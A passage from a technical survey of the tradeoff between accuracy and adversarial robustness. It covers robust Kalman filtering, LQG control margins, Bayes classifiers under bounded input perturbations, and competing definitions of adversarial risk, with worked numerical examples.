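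Their simulations agree with the theorem, although the tests somewhat favour the robust filter. In one, a simulated vehicle follows a set path using a camera with a modelled noise variance of 0.1. The Kalman filter tracks the path better when the actual variance is near 0.1, and a robust filter with λ = 0.307 tracks it better when the variance is 2.5. This robust filter is the Kalman filter for a variance of about 3.4, so the test variance of 2.5 is much closer to the variance it is designed for than to the modelled 0.1.

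Another test uses non-Gaussian camera errors for clear and rainy weather from CARLA, a driving simulator. Of six filters, the most accurate in clear weather is also the most sensitive. But sensitivity here is the increase in error divided by the clear-weather error, so a more accurate filter has a higher sensitivity even when its error rises by the same absolute amount as the other filters' errors.

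### When an adversary alters the measurements

Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation*, use an adversary like the one in regression. They stack all measurements from a fixed period into one vector Y and estimate the state x at some time in that period as LY, where L is a matrix. The adversary knows x and Y and may add any shift δ of Euclidean length at most r to Y. The robust estimator minimises the adversarial risk AR(L), with the squared length of x − L(Y + δ) as the loss.

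When r = 0, the minimiser is the Kalman filter, or the Kalman smoother if the state estimate also uses later measurements.

In regression with a single outcome, the adversary only has to choose whether to push the prediction up or down. A state has several components, so the adversary has to weigh two aims: to enlarge the error e = x − LY in the direction it already has, and to use the shifts to which the estimate responds most strongly. The singular value decomposition of L separates these. It provides directions vᵢ in the measurements and uᵢ in the state, such that a unit shift along vᵢ moves the estimate by σᵢ along uᵢ. The worst shift has the component

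−σᵢ(uᵢ·e) / (μ − σᵢ²)

along each vᵢ. The number μ is at least as large as the largest σᵢ², and a simple root search finds the value that gives the shift a length of exactly r. If e has no component in the most responsive direction, this formula may leave part of the budget over, and the adversary spends the rest in that direction.

Zhang and colleagues can compute the decomposition once for each L and reuse it for many simulated trajectories. Adversarial risk is convex in L, so stochastic gradient descent with suitably shrinking steps converges to the optimal robust estimator. The expected damage has no closed formula, but they bound it from both sides:

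2r·E‖Lᵀe‖ + r²·a ≤ AR(L) − SR(L) ≤ 2r·E‖Lᵀe‖ + r²·b,

where a and b are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of LᵀL. The bounds differ only in the r² term, so they are close for small budgets. For a single state component the upper bound is exact and agrees with the regression formula with label noise.

Noisy measurements never determine the state completely, so even the Kalman filter makes errors that the adversary can amplify. As with label noise in regression, this makes the filter suboptimal under this attack for any budget above zero.

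### The role of observability

State estimation adds a question that static regression does not have, namely how clearly the dynamics reveal the state to the sensors. Zhang and colleagues measure this with the observability gramian,

W = Σ (Aᵗ)ᵀCᵀC·Aᵗ,

summed over the times t of the measurements. For a starting state x₀, the number x₀ᵀWx₀ is the sum of the squared measurements that would follow without noise. A small eigenvalue of W means that some large change in the state would barely show in the measurements. Inferring that part of the state can require large weights, which also magnify an attack.

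One system that Zhang and colleagues test has two state components. The sensor measures the first, which grows at every step by ρ times the second. The task is to estimate the starting state from six measurements, which an adversary can shift by a total length of up to r = 0.5. If ρ = 0.1, a shift of length 0.42 is enough to make the measurements match a starting state whose second component is larger by 1 and whose first is smaller by 0.25. The random measurement noise is typically larger, with a total length of about 0.77. If ρ = √10, matching any starting state whose second component is larger by 1 takes a shift of at least 13. Zhang and colleagues find that the robust smoother has a much lower adversarial risk than the Kalman smoother when observability is low, and that this advantage shrinks as ρ grows.

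The bounds for the Kalman filter follow the same pattern. The lower bound on the damage rises as W becomes smaller overall, and the upper bound falls as the smallest eigenvalue of W grows. But poorer observability does not always increase the damage. Suppose the state is one number with variance 1, and a single measurement equals the state times a fixed factor, plus noise of variance 0.1. At r = 0.5, an attack adds 0.43 to the Kalman estimator's error if the factor is 1, and 1.52 if it is 0.32. At a factor of 0.01 it adds only 0.08, because the measurement is then almost useless and the estimator gives it little weight. The lower bound accounts for this because it includes the size of C as a factor.

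These bounds measure how much an attack harms the Kalman filter, not how much better another filter would do. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023) come closer to that comparison in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, where they bound the accuracy that a robust design loses on undisturbed data. They consider a system that runs indefinitely and an adversary who can't see future noise. For estimation as well as control, the severity of the tradeoff again depends on the system. The loss of accuracy is small when every part of the state is easy to observe.

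The linearity of these filters does not seem to cause the conflict between accuracy and robustness. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small neural network as an estimator and obtained roughly the same frontier. They used gradient steps to search for harmful shifts to the network's inputs, a method that can underestimate the network's adversarial risk but not overestimate it.

They also tested a sensor error that varied as a sine wave and was not chosen by an adversary. The robust filter did substantially better than the Kalman filter with this error and worse without it. It also beat the H∞ filter, a classical design that minimises the worst-case effect of disturbances of limited energy, and did slightly better than a compromise between the H∞ and Kalman filters.

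### Doyle's result on optimal control

Control engineers met an older form of this problem in linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, which feeds the Kalman filter's estimate into the controller that would be optimal if the state were known. This minimises the expected cost under the model. When the controller can measure the state exactly, the optimal design remains stable even if the control input is only half as strong as modelled. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that no such margin is guaranteed when the controller uses the Kalman filter's estimate instead.

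Doyle's counterexample has two state components and an input whose real strength is m times the modelled strength. Stability requires

m < 1 + 1/(d·f), with d = 2 + √(4 + s) and f = 2 + √(4 + q),

where s is the intensity of the process noise and q the weight of the state in the cost. Both d and f exceed 4, so no choice of s and q tolerates an input that is 6.25% too strong. If both are 100, an excess of 0.01% makes the system unstable.

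The failure is more abrupt than in regression, where adversarial risk grows smoothly with the size of the allowed perturbation. Doyle's single example rules out a general guarantee but does not show that every LQG controller is fragile. Doyle concludes that designers have to check the margins of each design.

He also suggests designing the filter for fictitious process noise, which gives up some of its optimality. Al Makdah and colleagues' robust filters instead assume extra measurement noise. In a scalar filter, extra process noise raises the gain and extra measurement noise lowers it, so the right correction depends on which part of the model may be wrong.

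### When the adversary can also disturb the state

More recent work often lets the whole noise distribution vary. *Distributionally Robust Kalman Filtering over Finite and Infinite-Horizon* (Kargin, Malik and colleagues, 2024) minimises the worst mean squared error over all distributions within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the modelled one. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The distributions cover noise in both the state and the measurements, and noise at different times can be correlated. *Residual-Aware Distributionally Robust EKF* (2026) uses similar sets of distributions for the extended Kalman filter, which handles nonlinear systems by approximating them as linear.

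Kargin and colleagues remark that the conflict disappears in their problem if the estimator may use future measurements as well as past ones. The estimator that is optimal for the modelled noise then remains optimal at every distance. In Zhang and colleagues' problem, by contrast, even a smoother with access to all measurements can be improved. The adversary there can alter only the measurements, so giving them less weight always provides some protection. When the adversary can also disturb the state, giving the measurements less weight makes the estimator miss more of those disturbances. The conflict returns for a filter, which must produce each estimate before later measurements arrive.

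An attacker may also replace the measurements entirely. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (Stafström, Arnström and colleagues, 2026) studies this case for attackers who keep the difference between reported and predicted measurements below an alarm threshold. It bounds the largest error at any moment instead of the average squared error. In a system with two state components and a threshold that never causes false alarms, the bound for the Kalman filter is 1.22 in normal operation and 19.37 under attack. About 5 of the 19.37 comes from ordinary disturbances that the filter cannot correct without real measurements, and about 14 comes from the false measurements. Ignoring the sensors would give a bound of about 5 with or without an attack.

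Stafström and colleagues also design gains that minimise a weighted sum of measures of the two kinds of error. On 100 randomly generated stable systems, the bound under attack is closer to the bound in normal operation with these gains than with the Kalman filter, but the bound in normal operation is usually higher.

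## Classification with known distributions: the Bayes classifier under attack

In classification, the true model's predictor is the Bayes classifier. An attack can add errors only by pushing inputs across the boundary between two classes, so the damage depends on how many inputs lie near that boundary.

With Gaussian classes, we can compare the Bayes classifier exactly with the optimal robust predictor. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the inputs of class y follow a Gaussian distribution around yμ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. If both classes are equally common, the Bayes classifier predicts the sign of μ·x, so its boundary lies halfway between the two means. Its standard risk is Φ(−‖μ‖/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. An attack that can move each input by a Euclidean distance of up to r raises the risk to Φ(−(‖μ‖ − r)/σ).

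No other rule has a lower adversarial risk. Against any classifier, the adversary can shift every input by r in the direction from its own class mean to the other. The shifted inputs have the same distribution as data from two Gaussian classes whose means lie ‖μ‖ − r from the midpoint, so any classifier errs on them with probability at least Φ(−(‖μ‖ − r)/σ). *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) uses this argument to prove that the best linear rule for Gaussian classes is the best of all rules, including nonlinear ones.

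In this case, the most accurate rule is thus also the most robust one for every budget below ‖μ‖. At larger budgets, the adversary can make the two classes indistinguishable, so every rule errs at least half the time. The agreement between accuracy and robustness depends on equal class sizes, equal spread in all directions and the Euclidean norm.

### Unequal class sizes

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) derives optimal robust classifiers for two and three Gaussian classes of any relative size. When the class sizes are unequal, the optimal robust predictor differs from the Bayes classifier.

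Suppose there is a single input, the class means are 1 and −1, the standard deviation is 1, 10% of cases are positive and the attack budget is r = 0.5. The Bayes classifier predicts "positive" above ln(9)/2 ≈ 1.10, the point where the two classes are equally probable. The attack can move the means to 0.5 and −0.5. The Bayes threshold for these shifted classes is ln(9)/(2 × 0.5) ≈ 2.20, which is also the optimal robust threshold for the original data.

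| Rule | Standard risk | Adversarial risk at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier (threshold 1.10) | 7.0% | 12.2% |
| Optimal robust predictor (threshold 2.20) | 8.9% | 9.9% |
| Always "negative" | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Under attack, the Bayes classifier does worse than a rule that ignores the input. It mislabels only 5.5% of the negative cases, but these are nine times as common as the positive ones, so they contribute 4.9 percentage points of its 12.2% error rate. The robust rule avoids almost all of these errors by rarely answering "positive". It misses 88% of the positive cases without an attack and 96% with one, compared with 54% and 73% for the Bayes classifier. Both risks count every error equally, so a rule can have a low risk while missing most of the positive cases. If those were patients with a disease, few people would prefer the robust rule.

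Dobriban and colleagues find that the conflict between accuracy and robustness grows as the classes become less balanced, but in the example this is true only up to a point. Switching from the Bayes classifier to the robust rule does not reduce accuracy when half the cases are positive, and reduces it by 2.1 percentage points when a quarter are. The loss is 1.9 points at 10% and only 0.05 points at 1%, because at 1% both rules classify almost every case as negative.

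### Unequal spread

The two rules can also differ when the classes are equally common but the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. With a shared covariance matrix Σ, the Bayes classifier answers with the sign of w·x, where w = Σ⁻¹μ. For a Euclidean attack, Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives the weights of the optimal robust predictor as

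w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ solves τ‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖ = r.

Kumano credits earlier papers with closely related formulas. Like the ridge penalty in the regression results, the matrix τI reduces the weight on inputs that vary little.

Suppose the first input has class means ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, while the second has class means ±0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The second input separates the classes much better, because its means are six standard deviations apart instead of two. But an adversary with a Euclidean budget of 0.1 can move the second input by ten standard deviations.

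| Rule | Weights | Standard risk | Adversarial risk at r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | (1, 300) | 0.08% | almost 100% |
| First input only | (1, 0) | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Optimal robust predictor | (0.905, 0.284) | 15.6% | 18.3% |

The Bayes classifier is almost perfect on unaltered inputs but almost always wrong under attack, where always giving the same answer would be right half the time. Without an attack, the robust rule makes about 200 times as many errors as the Bayes classifier, so the better choice depends heavily on how likely an attack is.

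Under maximum-norm attacks, the robust rule can differ from the Bayes classifier even when all inputs have the same variance. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* gives a general formula that replaces μ with μ − rz, where rz is the permitted shift that makes the two classes hardest to tell apart. For independent unit-variance inputs and a maximum-norm attack, this shrinks each component of μ toward zero by r, stopping at zero. The robust rule therefore ignores every input whose mean the adversary can cancel, although the Bayes classifier uses them all. With balanced classes, the two rules are the same only if the nonzero components of μ all have the same size.

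### Fitting the distribution under attack

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) estimate the distribution itself instead of choosing a boundary directly. They fit a mean and a covariance matrix to two balanced Gaussian classes by maximum likelihood, which selects the parameters that make the data most probable. With unlimited data, this recovers the true μ and Σ. The robust version first lets an adversary shift each input, within a fixed Euclidean distance, to where the fitted model makes it least probable.

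The robust fit still recovers the true mean but not the true covariance. In each principal direction, a true variance of v becomes

v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4),

where 1/λ is zero without an attack and positive with one. A large variance grows by about 2/λ, while a very small one rises to about 1/λ. Ilyas and colleagues prove this for sufficiently small budgets and for a slightly relaxed version of the problem, which approaches the original one exponentially fast as the number of inputs grows.

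In the two-input example, setting 1/λ to 0.01 corresponds to shifts with a typical length of about 0.1. The first input's variance rises from 1 to 1.02, and the second's from 0.0001 to 0.011, roughly 110 times its true value. The fitted model therefore treats the second input as far noisier than it is. A classifier built from these parameters has weights (0.98, 2.71), a standard risk of 13.9% and an adversarial risk of 21.5%.

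The best parameters under attack are thus provably not the true ones, but this doesn't always change the classifier. If all variances are equal, the robust fit raises them by the same amount, and the boundary doesn't move. The robust fit has an adversarial risk of 21.5%, above the optimum of 18.3%, because it minimises a worst-case likelihood loss instead of the number of errors.

Ilyas and colleagues trace the vulnerability to a mismatch between two measures of distance: under the fitted model, a shift's size is relative to the variance in its direction, while the adversary's budget treats all directions alike. They show that when the adversary is penalized for longer shifts rather than held to a fixed limit, attacks harm the classifier with the true parameters least if the total variance is spread evenly over all directions.

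More data does not remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness. Kumano studies linear transformers, simplified versions of the neural networks behind language models. The network receives labelled examples along with the input to classify, and must infer the task from them without changing its parameters. Every task has two balanced Gaussian classes with the same μ and Σ, but in a randomly rotated coordinate system. For attack budgets below ‖μ‖, a sufficiently deep network trained under attack approaches the lowest possible adversarial risk on new tasks as the numbers of tasks and examples grow.

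A network trained without attacks stays above that minimum by a fixed amount, even with unlimited tasks and examples. The exception is when the covariance matrix Σ leaves the direction of μ unchanged, because the Bayes classifier is then already the most robust rule. Kumano also proves that training under attack can reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs even with unlimited data, so the loss of accuracy does not come from having too few examples.

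Kumano's tests on images show a similar pattern, though nobody knows the true distribution there. Six-layer transformers learned to separate pairs of image classes, and the tests used classes that had not appeared in training:

| Training | Tiny ImageNet, clean / attacked accuracy | Caltech-256, clean / attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Without attacks | 77.4% / 27.6% | 78.0% / 23.8% |
| With attacks | 67.0% / 52.8% | 74.6% / 62.4% |

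Accuracy is lower by about 10 percentage points on the first dataset and 3 on the second. With standard deviations of 3 to 6 points across five runs, the second difference could be due to chance.

### One reliable input and many weak ones

The best-known argument for a conflict between accuracy and robustness uses a mixture of reliable and unreliable inputs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, construct the data as follows:

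- The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
- The first input equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Tsipras and colleagues use p = 0.95 as their example.
- Each of d further inputs is Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.
- The adversary can shift every input by up to r = 2η, measured in the maximum norm.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of any single weak input matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of the weak inputs has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. The Bayes classifier combines this average with the first input and errs about 0.05% of the time.

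Shifting every weak input by 0.06 changes their means from 0.03y to −0.03y. The weak inputs then have exactly the distribution they would have under the opposite label, and the Bayes classifier is right less than 1% of the time. A rule that uses only the first input is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a shift of 0.06 cannot change the sign of 1 or −1. Going beyond 95% accuracy requires using the weak inputs, whose means the adversary can reverse.

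Their Theorem 2.1 makes this precise. Any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has an accuracy of at most

δ·p/(1 − p)

against a maximum-norm adversary with a budget of at least 2η. For p = 0.95 the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier that is right in 99% of unaltered cases is therefore right in at most 19% of cases under attack, and one with a standard accuracy of 96% in at most 76%.

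The bound follows from comparing how often each class produces the same kind of example with and without the attack. In some examples, the first number is +1 but the weak inputs follow the distribution of class −1. Without an attack, all such examples belong to class −1 and make up 5% of it. Under attack, they make up 95% of class +1. A classifier that answers +1 for them is therefore right under attack but wrong without one. For each percentage point of standard accuracy it loses on these examples, it can gain at most 19 points under attack. The gain per point is much smaller for examples whose first number agrees with the weak inputs.

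Theorem 2.1 covers any classifier, and the argument above does not depend on linearity, although Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, say that the example rules out combining low standard risk with low adversarial risk among linear classifiers. A separate theorem by Tsipras and colleagues compares linear classifiers trained with and without attacks. For η ≥ 4/√d and p ≤ 0.975, a linear support vector machine trained without attacks has a standard accuracy above 99% and an accuracy below 1% under attack. If it is trained under attack, both accuracies equal p.

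The theorem depends on the budget. At r = 0.01, the attack reduces the weak inputs' means only from 0.03 to 0.02. The Bayes classifier is still right about 99% of the time under this attack, so it beats using the first input alone on both accuracy and robustness. Accuracy and robustness conflict once the adversary can cancel most of the signal in the weak inputs.

Real images seem to contain patterns of this kind. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. Standard training gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while adversarial training removed the weight from the weakest ones. Leaving those pixels out from the start also produced a robust classifier, without adversarial training. Adding them back increased accuracy but reduced robustness.

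Ilyas and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They slightly changed images from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten kinds of objects, until a standard network assigned each one to a randomly chosen class. They labelled each image with that class, so most of the labels would look wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for training on the original data and 10% for guessing. When they chose the new labels by a fixed rule instead, so that a network relying on the visible contents of the pictures would learn the wrong classes, accuracy was still 43.7%.

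The tiny changes must therefore contain information that also helps to classify untouched photographs, so a predictor optimized only for accuracy may use it. The experiment does not show how much the best possible image classifier would need it, because larger and more stable patterns might provide the same information.

### When the set of models is too simple

In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) accepts that Tsipras and colleagues found a real conflict between accuracy and robustness in their data, but doubts that it explains the behaviour of image classifiers. People seem to classify images both accurately and robustly, so Nakkiran assumes that a rule that does both exists. Training may fail to find it because current models are too simple to represent it.

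Nakkiran's first example has n inputs, each of which equals the label y with probability 0.51 and −y otherwise. A linear rule that predicts the sign of their sum is very accurate when n is large. With 40,000 inputs, the sum has a mean of 800y and a standard deviation of about 200, so the rule is wrong about 0.003% of the time. An adversary with a maximum-norm budget of 0.5 can change each input by 0.5 and the sum by 20,000, so the rule always fails under attack.

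Nakkiran's remedy is to round every input to the nearer of −1 and 1 before adding. This undoes every shift below 1, so the adversarial risk is then 0.003% too. No linear rule can achieve this, because the adversarial risk of every linear rule stays above a fixed positive level however many inputs there are. Among linear rules with weights of 0 or 1, Nakkiran also proves a tradeoff of the form

AR + SR^γ ≥ 1

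for some positive constant γ that does not depend on n. As the standard risk of such a rule approaches zero, its adversarial risk must approach 100%.

The sum and the rounded sum give the same answer for every input that the distribution can produce, so both are Bayes classifiers. They differ only on altered inputs. The true distribution therefore does not force a choice between accuracy and robustness, although a restriction to linear rules does. Rounding does not remove the trade-off in the example of Tsipras and colleagues, because their weak inputs are Gaussian. Every value can occur under either label, so no preprocessing can reveal which values the adversary has changed.

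Nakkiran's second example shows that a simple preprocessing step isn't always enough. The inputs include a string z of random bits, and the label is g(z), where g is a function that takes exponentially long to compute. Another input encodes the label as a small signal, either 0 or ε. A simple classifier can read this signal and make no errors, but an adversary with a budget of order ε can erase the signal. A robust classifier therefore has to compute g(z) from the bits. Such a classifier exists and makes no errors under attack, but it would take too long to run on long strings.

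Nakkiran admits that such a hard function is unlikely to occur in nature and suggests that g only has to be too hard for the networks in use. Under this explanation, larger or different networks could eventually remove the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues question the assumption about people, who are less accurate than trained models on some image benchmarks. People may do worse there because they ignore fragile patterns that the models use. The two examples prove that both explanations are possible, but not which one applies to photographs.

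Ilyas and colleagues describe a third possibility, in which one rule is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust on the data, but training with any standard loss selects another rule that is just as accurate and not robust. Adversarial training then improves robustness without reducing accuracy.

### Several rules can be equally robust

Equally robust rules can differ in accuracy even when the data have no gaps. Suppose x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the label is the sign of x, and an attacker can shift x by up to 0.1. Under attack, a rule that predicts "positive" above a threshold t misclassifies negative inputs above t − 0.1 and positive inputs below t + 0.1. For any t between −0.1 and 0.1, these inputs cover an interval of length 0.2, so the adversarial risk is 10%.

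No rule does better, because the adversary can move both each positive input a below 0.2 and the negative input a − 0.2 to a − 0.1. Whichever label the rule assigns there is wrong for one of the two inputs, and these errors add up to at least 10% of all cases.

Every threshold from −0.1 to 0.1 is therefore optimal under attack, but their standard risk, |t|/2, ranges from 0 to 5%. The Bayes classifier, with t = 0, is both the most accurate and one of the most robust. Someone who trained only for robustness and got t = 0.1 might conclude that robustness lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points, although it requires no loss of accuracy here.

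The rule that minimises standard risk in this example is unique except for its prediction at zero. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) reports that Frank found a distribution whose Bayes classifier is unique but whose optimal robust predictor is not unique at any positive budget. For two one-dimensional Gaussian classes with the same variance and different means, the optimal robust predictor is unique exactly when the budget is less than half the distance between the means. General conditions for uniqueness remain an open problem for well-behaved distributions.

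*A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* states that two optimal robust rules can be combined into another optimal robust rule, either by predicting "positive" whenever at least one of them does or by predicting "positive" only when both do.

### How far the robust boundary moves

For small budgets, the robust boundary often stays close to the boundary of the Bayes classifier. Morris and colleagues measure the distance between the regions that the two rules classify as positive. Within any bounded part of the input space, this distance is at most a constant times r if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √r if it has corners. The theorem covers all classifiers and attacks in any norm, but the smoothness condition depends on the norm. The theorem also requires continuous class densities whose difference grows at least in proportion to the distance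 from the Bayes boundary.

In the example with 10% positive cases, the threshold moves by 1.10·r/(1 − r), which is roughly proportional to r when r is small. At r = 0.1, it moves only from 1.10 to 1.22. The robust rule then loses 0.05 percentage points of standard accuracy and lowers adversarial risk by 0.06 points, so the choice between the two rules hardly matters. At r = 0.5, the robust rule loses almost 40 times as much standard accuracy.

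The constant in this theorem depends on the distribution and can be large. In the two-input example, the weights change only from (1, 300) to about (1, 290) at r = 0.001, but at r = 0.1 the boundary turns by about 72 degrees. A shift of 0.1 is small compared with the first input's standard deviation but very large compared with the second's. The theorem describes the limit as r approaches zero, and a budget that looks small may still be far from that limit.

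Morris and colleagues also extend their bounds to boundaries estimated from data, but with d inputs this requires on the order of r^(−Cd) examples, where the constant C is between 1.5 and 3. For ten inputs and r = 0.1, that is at least about 10¹⁵ examples, ignoring constant factors.

The distance between boundaries does not tell us how many inputs an attacker can exploit. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, separate this from ordinary inaccuracy. They measure how far a rule's standard or adversarial risk exceeds the standard risk of the Bayes classifier, and call the difference excess risk. They also define boundary susceptibility as the probability that some permitted shift changes the rule's answer. For every rule and every distribution,

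½(E + B) ≤ adversarial excess risk ≤ E + B,

where E is the ordinary excess risk and B the boundary susceptibility.

This holds because there are only two kinds of input. If no permitted shift changes the rule's answer, the attack makes no difference and the rule has only its ordinary excess risk. If some shift changes the answer, the adversary can always cause an error. Without an attack, the Bayes classifier errs on such an input with probability between 0 and ½, so the rule's excess risk there is between ½ and 1.

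The example with 10% positive cases at r = 0.5 shows what the robust rule gains:

| Rule | Ordinary excess risk (E) | Boundary susceptibility (B) | Adversarial excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 0 | 8.3% | 5.2% |
| Optimal robust predictor | 1.9% | 2.3% | 2.9% |

The Bayes classifier has no ordinary excess risk, but its boundary lies where inputs are more common. The robust rule moves the boundary to where inputs are rarer, which reduces susceptibility by more than it reduces accuracy.

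With a more complicated distribution, the robust rule may also remove parts of the boundary. Suppose the more probable label alternates many times over short intervals, but is only slightly more probable than the other in each. The Bayes classifier switches its prediction at every alternation, so an attacker can change its prediction for inputs close to either side of each switch. A rule that predicts the same label throughout makes slightly more errors on unaltered inputs, but has no boundary there to attack.

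Zhang, Peng and Yang use such alternating patterns to find how large the conflict can become. In one case, the input is a single number between 0 and 1, the probability of a positive label changes at a limited rate, and the chance that this probability lies within t of 50% is at most of order √t. On the least favourable distributions of this kind, the Bayes classifier's adversarial excess risk is of order r^(1/2), while the best rule achieves r^(3/4). Ignoring constant factors, these are 0.01 and 0.001 at r = 0.0001. For some distributions, no rule can improve on the order r^(3/4), even when the distribution is known exactly.

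The same conflict affects methods that learn from n examples, where the best guaranteed ordinary excess risk falls like n^(−1/2). If the budget shrinks to zero more slowly than n^(−2/3), a method that achieves this rate for all such distributions cannot also achieve the best adversarial rate. At smaller budgets, sampling error dominates and one method can achieve both rates.

For r = n^(−1/2), the best adversarial excess risk falls as n^(−3/8), compared with n^(−1/3) for methods that also achieve the best ordinary rate. The ratio grows without limit, but only as n^(1/24), which is about 1.8 for a million examples, again ignoring constant factors. By the theorem, the two goals conflict over a wide range of budgets, but in this case the practical difference may be modest even for large samples.

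## How the definition of adversarial error changes the answer

The earlier sections define adversarial risk using the label of the original input, even if the shift moves that input to a point where a different label is correct. In the uniform example, where the label is the sign of a number between −1 and 1 and the budget is 0.1, an adversary can change 0.05 to −0.05. The true rule then outputs "negative", which is correct for −0.05 but counts as an error because the original input was positive.

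### Three definitions

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions in the literature by what they compare the prediction f(x + δ) with. If c(x) is the true label at x, an attack succeeds when some permitted shift δ gives

- original-label risk: f(x + δ) ≠ c(x)
- prediction-change risk: f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)
- moved-label risk: f(x + δ) ≠ c(x + δ)

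The three definitions are also called "corrupted instance", "prediction change" and "error region". Original-label risk is the adversarial risk used in the earlier sections. All three definitions are still in use. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026), for example, presents them together.

For the uniform example they give these results:

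| Rule | Standard risk | Original-label risk | Prediction-change risk | Moved-label risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rule (cut at 0) | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Cut at 0.001 | 0.05% | 10% | 10% | 10.05% |
| Cut at 0.1 | 5% | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Always "positive" | 50% | 50% | 0% | 55% |

The true rule's adversarial risk is 40 percentage points lower than the constant rule's if the label stays fixed when the input is perturbed, and 55 points lower if the label changes with the input. In the second case, the constant rule's risk is above 50% because the adversary can also push positive inputs below 0.1 across zero, where the rule's prediction of "positive" is wrong. If only changes of prediction count as errors, the constant rule does better, because it ignores its input and never changes its prediction.

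When the label can move, the cuts at 0 and 0.1 are no longer equally robust. The true rule, the cut at 0, gets a perfect score, but rules that are almost the same do not. The cut at 0.001 is wrong only between 0 and 0.001, yet the adversary can move any input between −0.1 and 0.101 into that gap. A learned rule that is off by a tiny amount is therefore about as vulnerable as it was with a fixed label.

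Diochnos and colleagues also describe when the definitions agree. If no permitted shift changes the true label, original-label and moved-label risk are the same. If the classifier is also right on every unaltered input, prediction-change risk equals both.

Without these conditions, the differences can be in either direction. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that answer "yes" to a random string of bits only if certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule checks 4 bits and a learned rule checks 20. An adversary needs to flip 10 bits on average to change the learned rule's answer, but at most 5 to make that answer wrong. The adversary sets the true rule's 4 bits to 1, so that "yes" becomes correct, and flips one more bit if needed to keep the learned rule's answer at "no". Counting changes of prediction therefore makes the learned rule look at least twice as robust as it is.

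Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, give an example in which the fixed label leads to the higher risk. The true label depends on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even, so flipping any one of those bits reverses it. If an attacker can flip at least one bit, the true rule has an original-label risk of 100% but a moved-label risk of zero. Gourdeau and colleagues prefer to let the label move because they want to count an attack only where the classifier disagrees with the true rule.

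### A definition under which the true model is robust

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, argue that the usual definition creates an apparent conflict between accuracy and robustness by penalising classifiers for following the true label. Their alternative uses a reference classifier g, such as human vision. A shift δ of size at most r is adversarial for f only if

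- f(x) = g(x), so f agrees with the reference before the attack;
- g(x + δ) = g(x), so the reference label does not change; and
- f(x + δ) ≠ g(x), so f disagrees with it after the attack.

Their adversarial risk is the probability that such a shift exists. It covers only the errors that the attack adds, and they minimise standard risk plus λ times this risk. In the uniform example, the constant rule makes all its errors without any attack, so its revised adversarial risk is zero and the sum is 50%.

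Their Theorem 1 assumes that g is a Bayes classifier, that f can be any measurable function, and that exact ties between the classes have probability zero. Every minimiser of the sum is then a Bayes classifier for every λ ≥ 0. For classification error, this follows because g has the lowest possible standard risk and a revised adversarial risk of zero, so any other minimiser must match it on standard risk.

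The theorem also covers the logistic loss, a smooth substitute for classification error that is easier to minimise. For this loss, the probability of a positive label must differ from 50% by more than some fixed γ > 0 at almost every input. Suggala and colleagues call this condition mild because γ can be very small, but it excludes two overlapping Gaussian classes, where the probability passes continuously through 50%.

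If the reference is not a Bayes classifier, the conflict between accuracy and robustness can return. A large λ then moves the solution towards the reference and away from the most accurate rule. This could happen when the reference is human vision, since people make mistakes.

Suggala and colleagues also show that the usual definition produces no conflict when there is a margin in distance, meaning that some Bayes classifier gives the same answer everywhere within r of almost every input. In their example, the inputs fill two squares with a gap of width 2 between them, and the label matches the side in 70% of cases. They trained linear classifiers on 100,000 examples under maximum-norm attacks. The standard risk stayed at 30%, the lowest possible value, up to r = 1, where the attacks just reach the middle of the gap. It could rise for larger r.

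They prove a partial converse as well. If no Bayes classifier has this margin, the minimisers of their sum under the usual definition are not Bayes classifiers once λ is large enough. The size of λ matters because the added errors equal adversarial risk minus standard risk:

SR + λ(AR − SR) = (1 − λ)SR + λAR.

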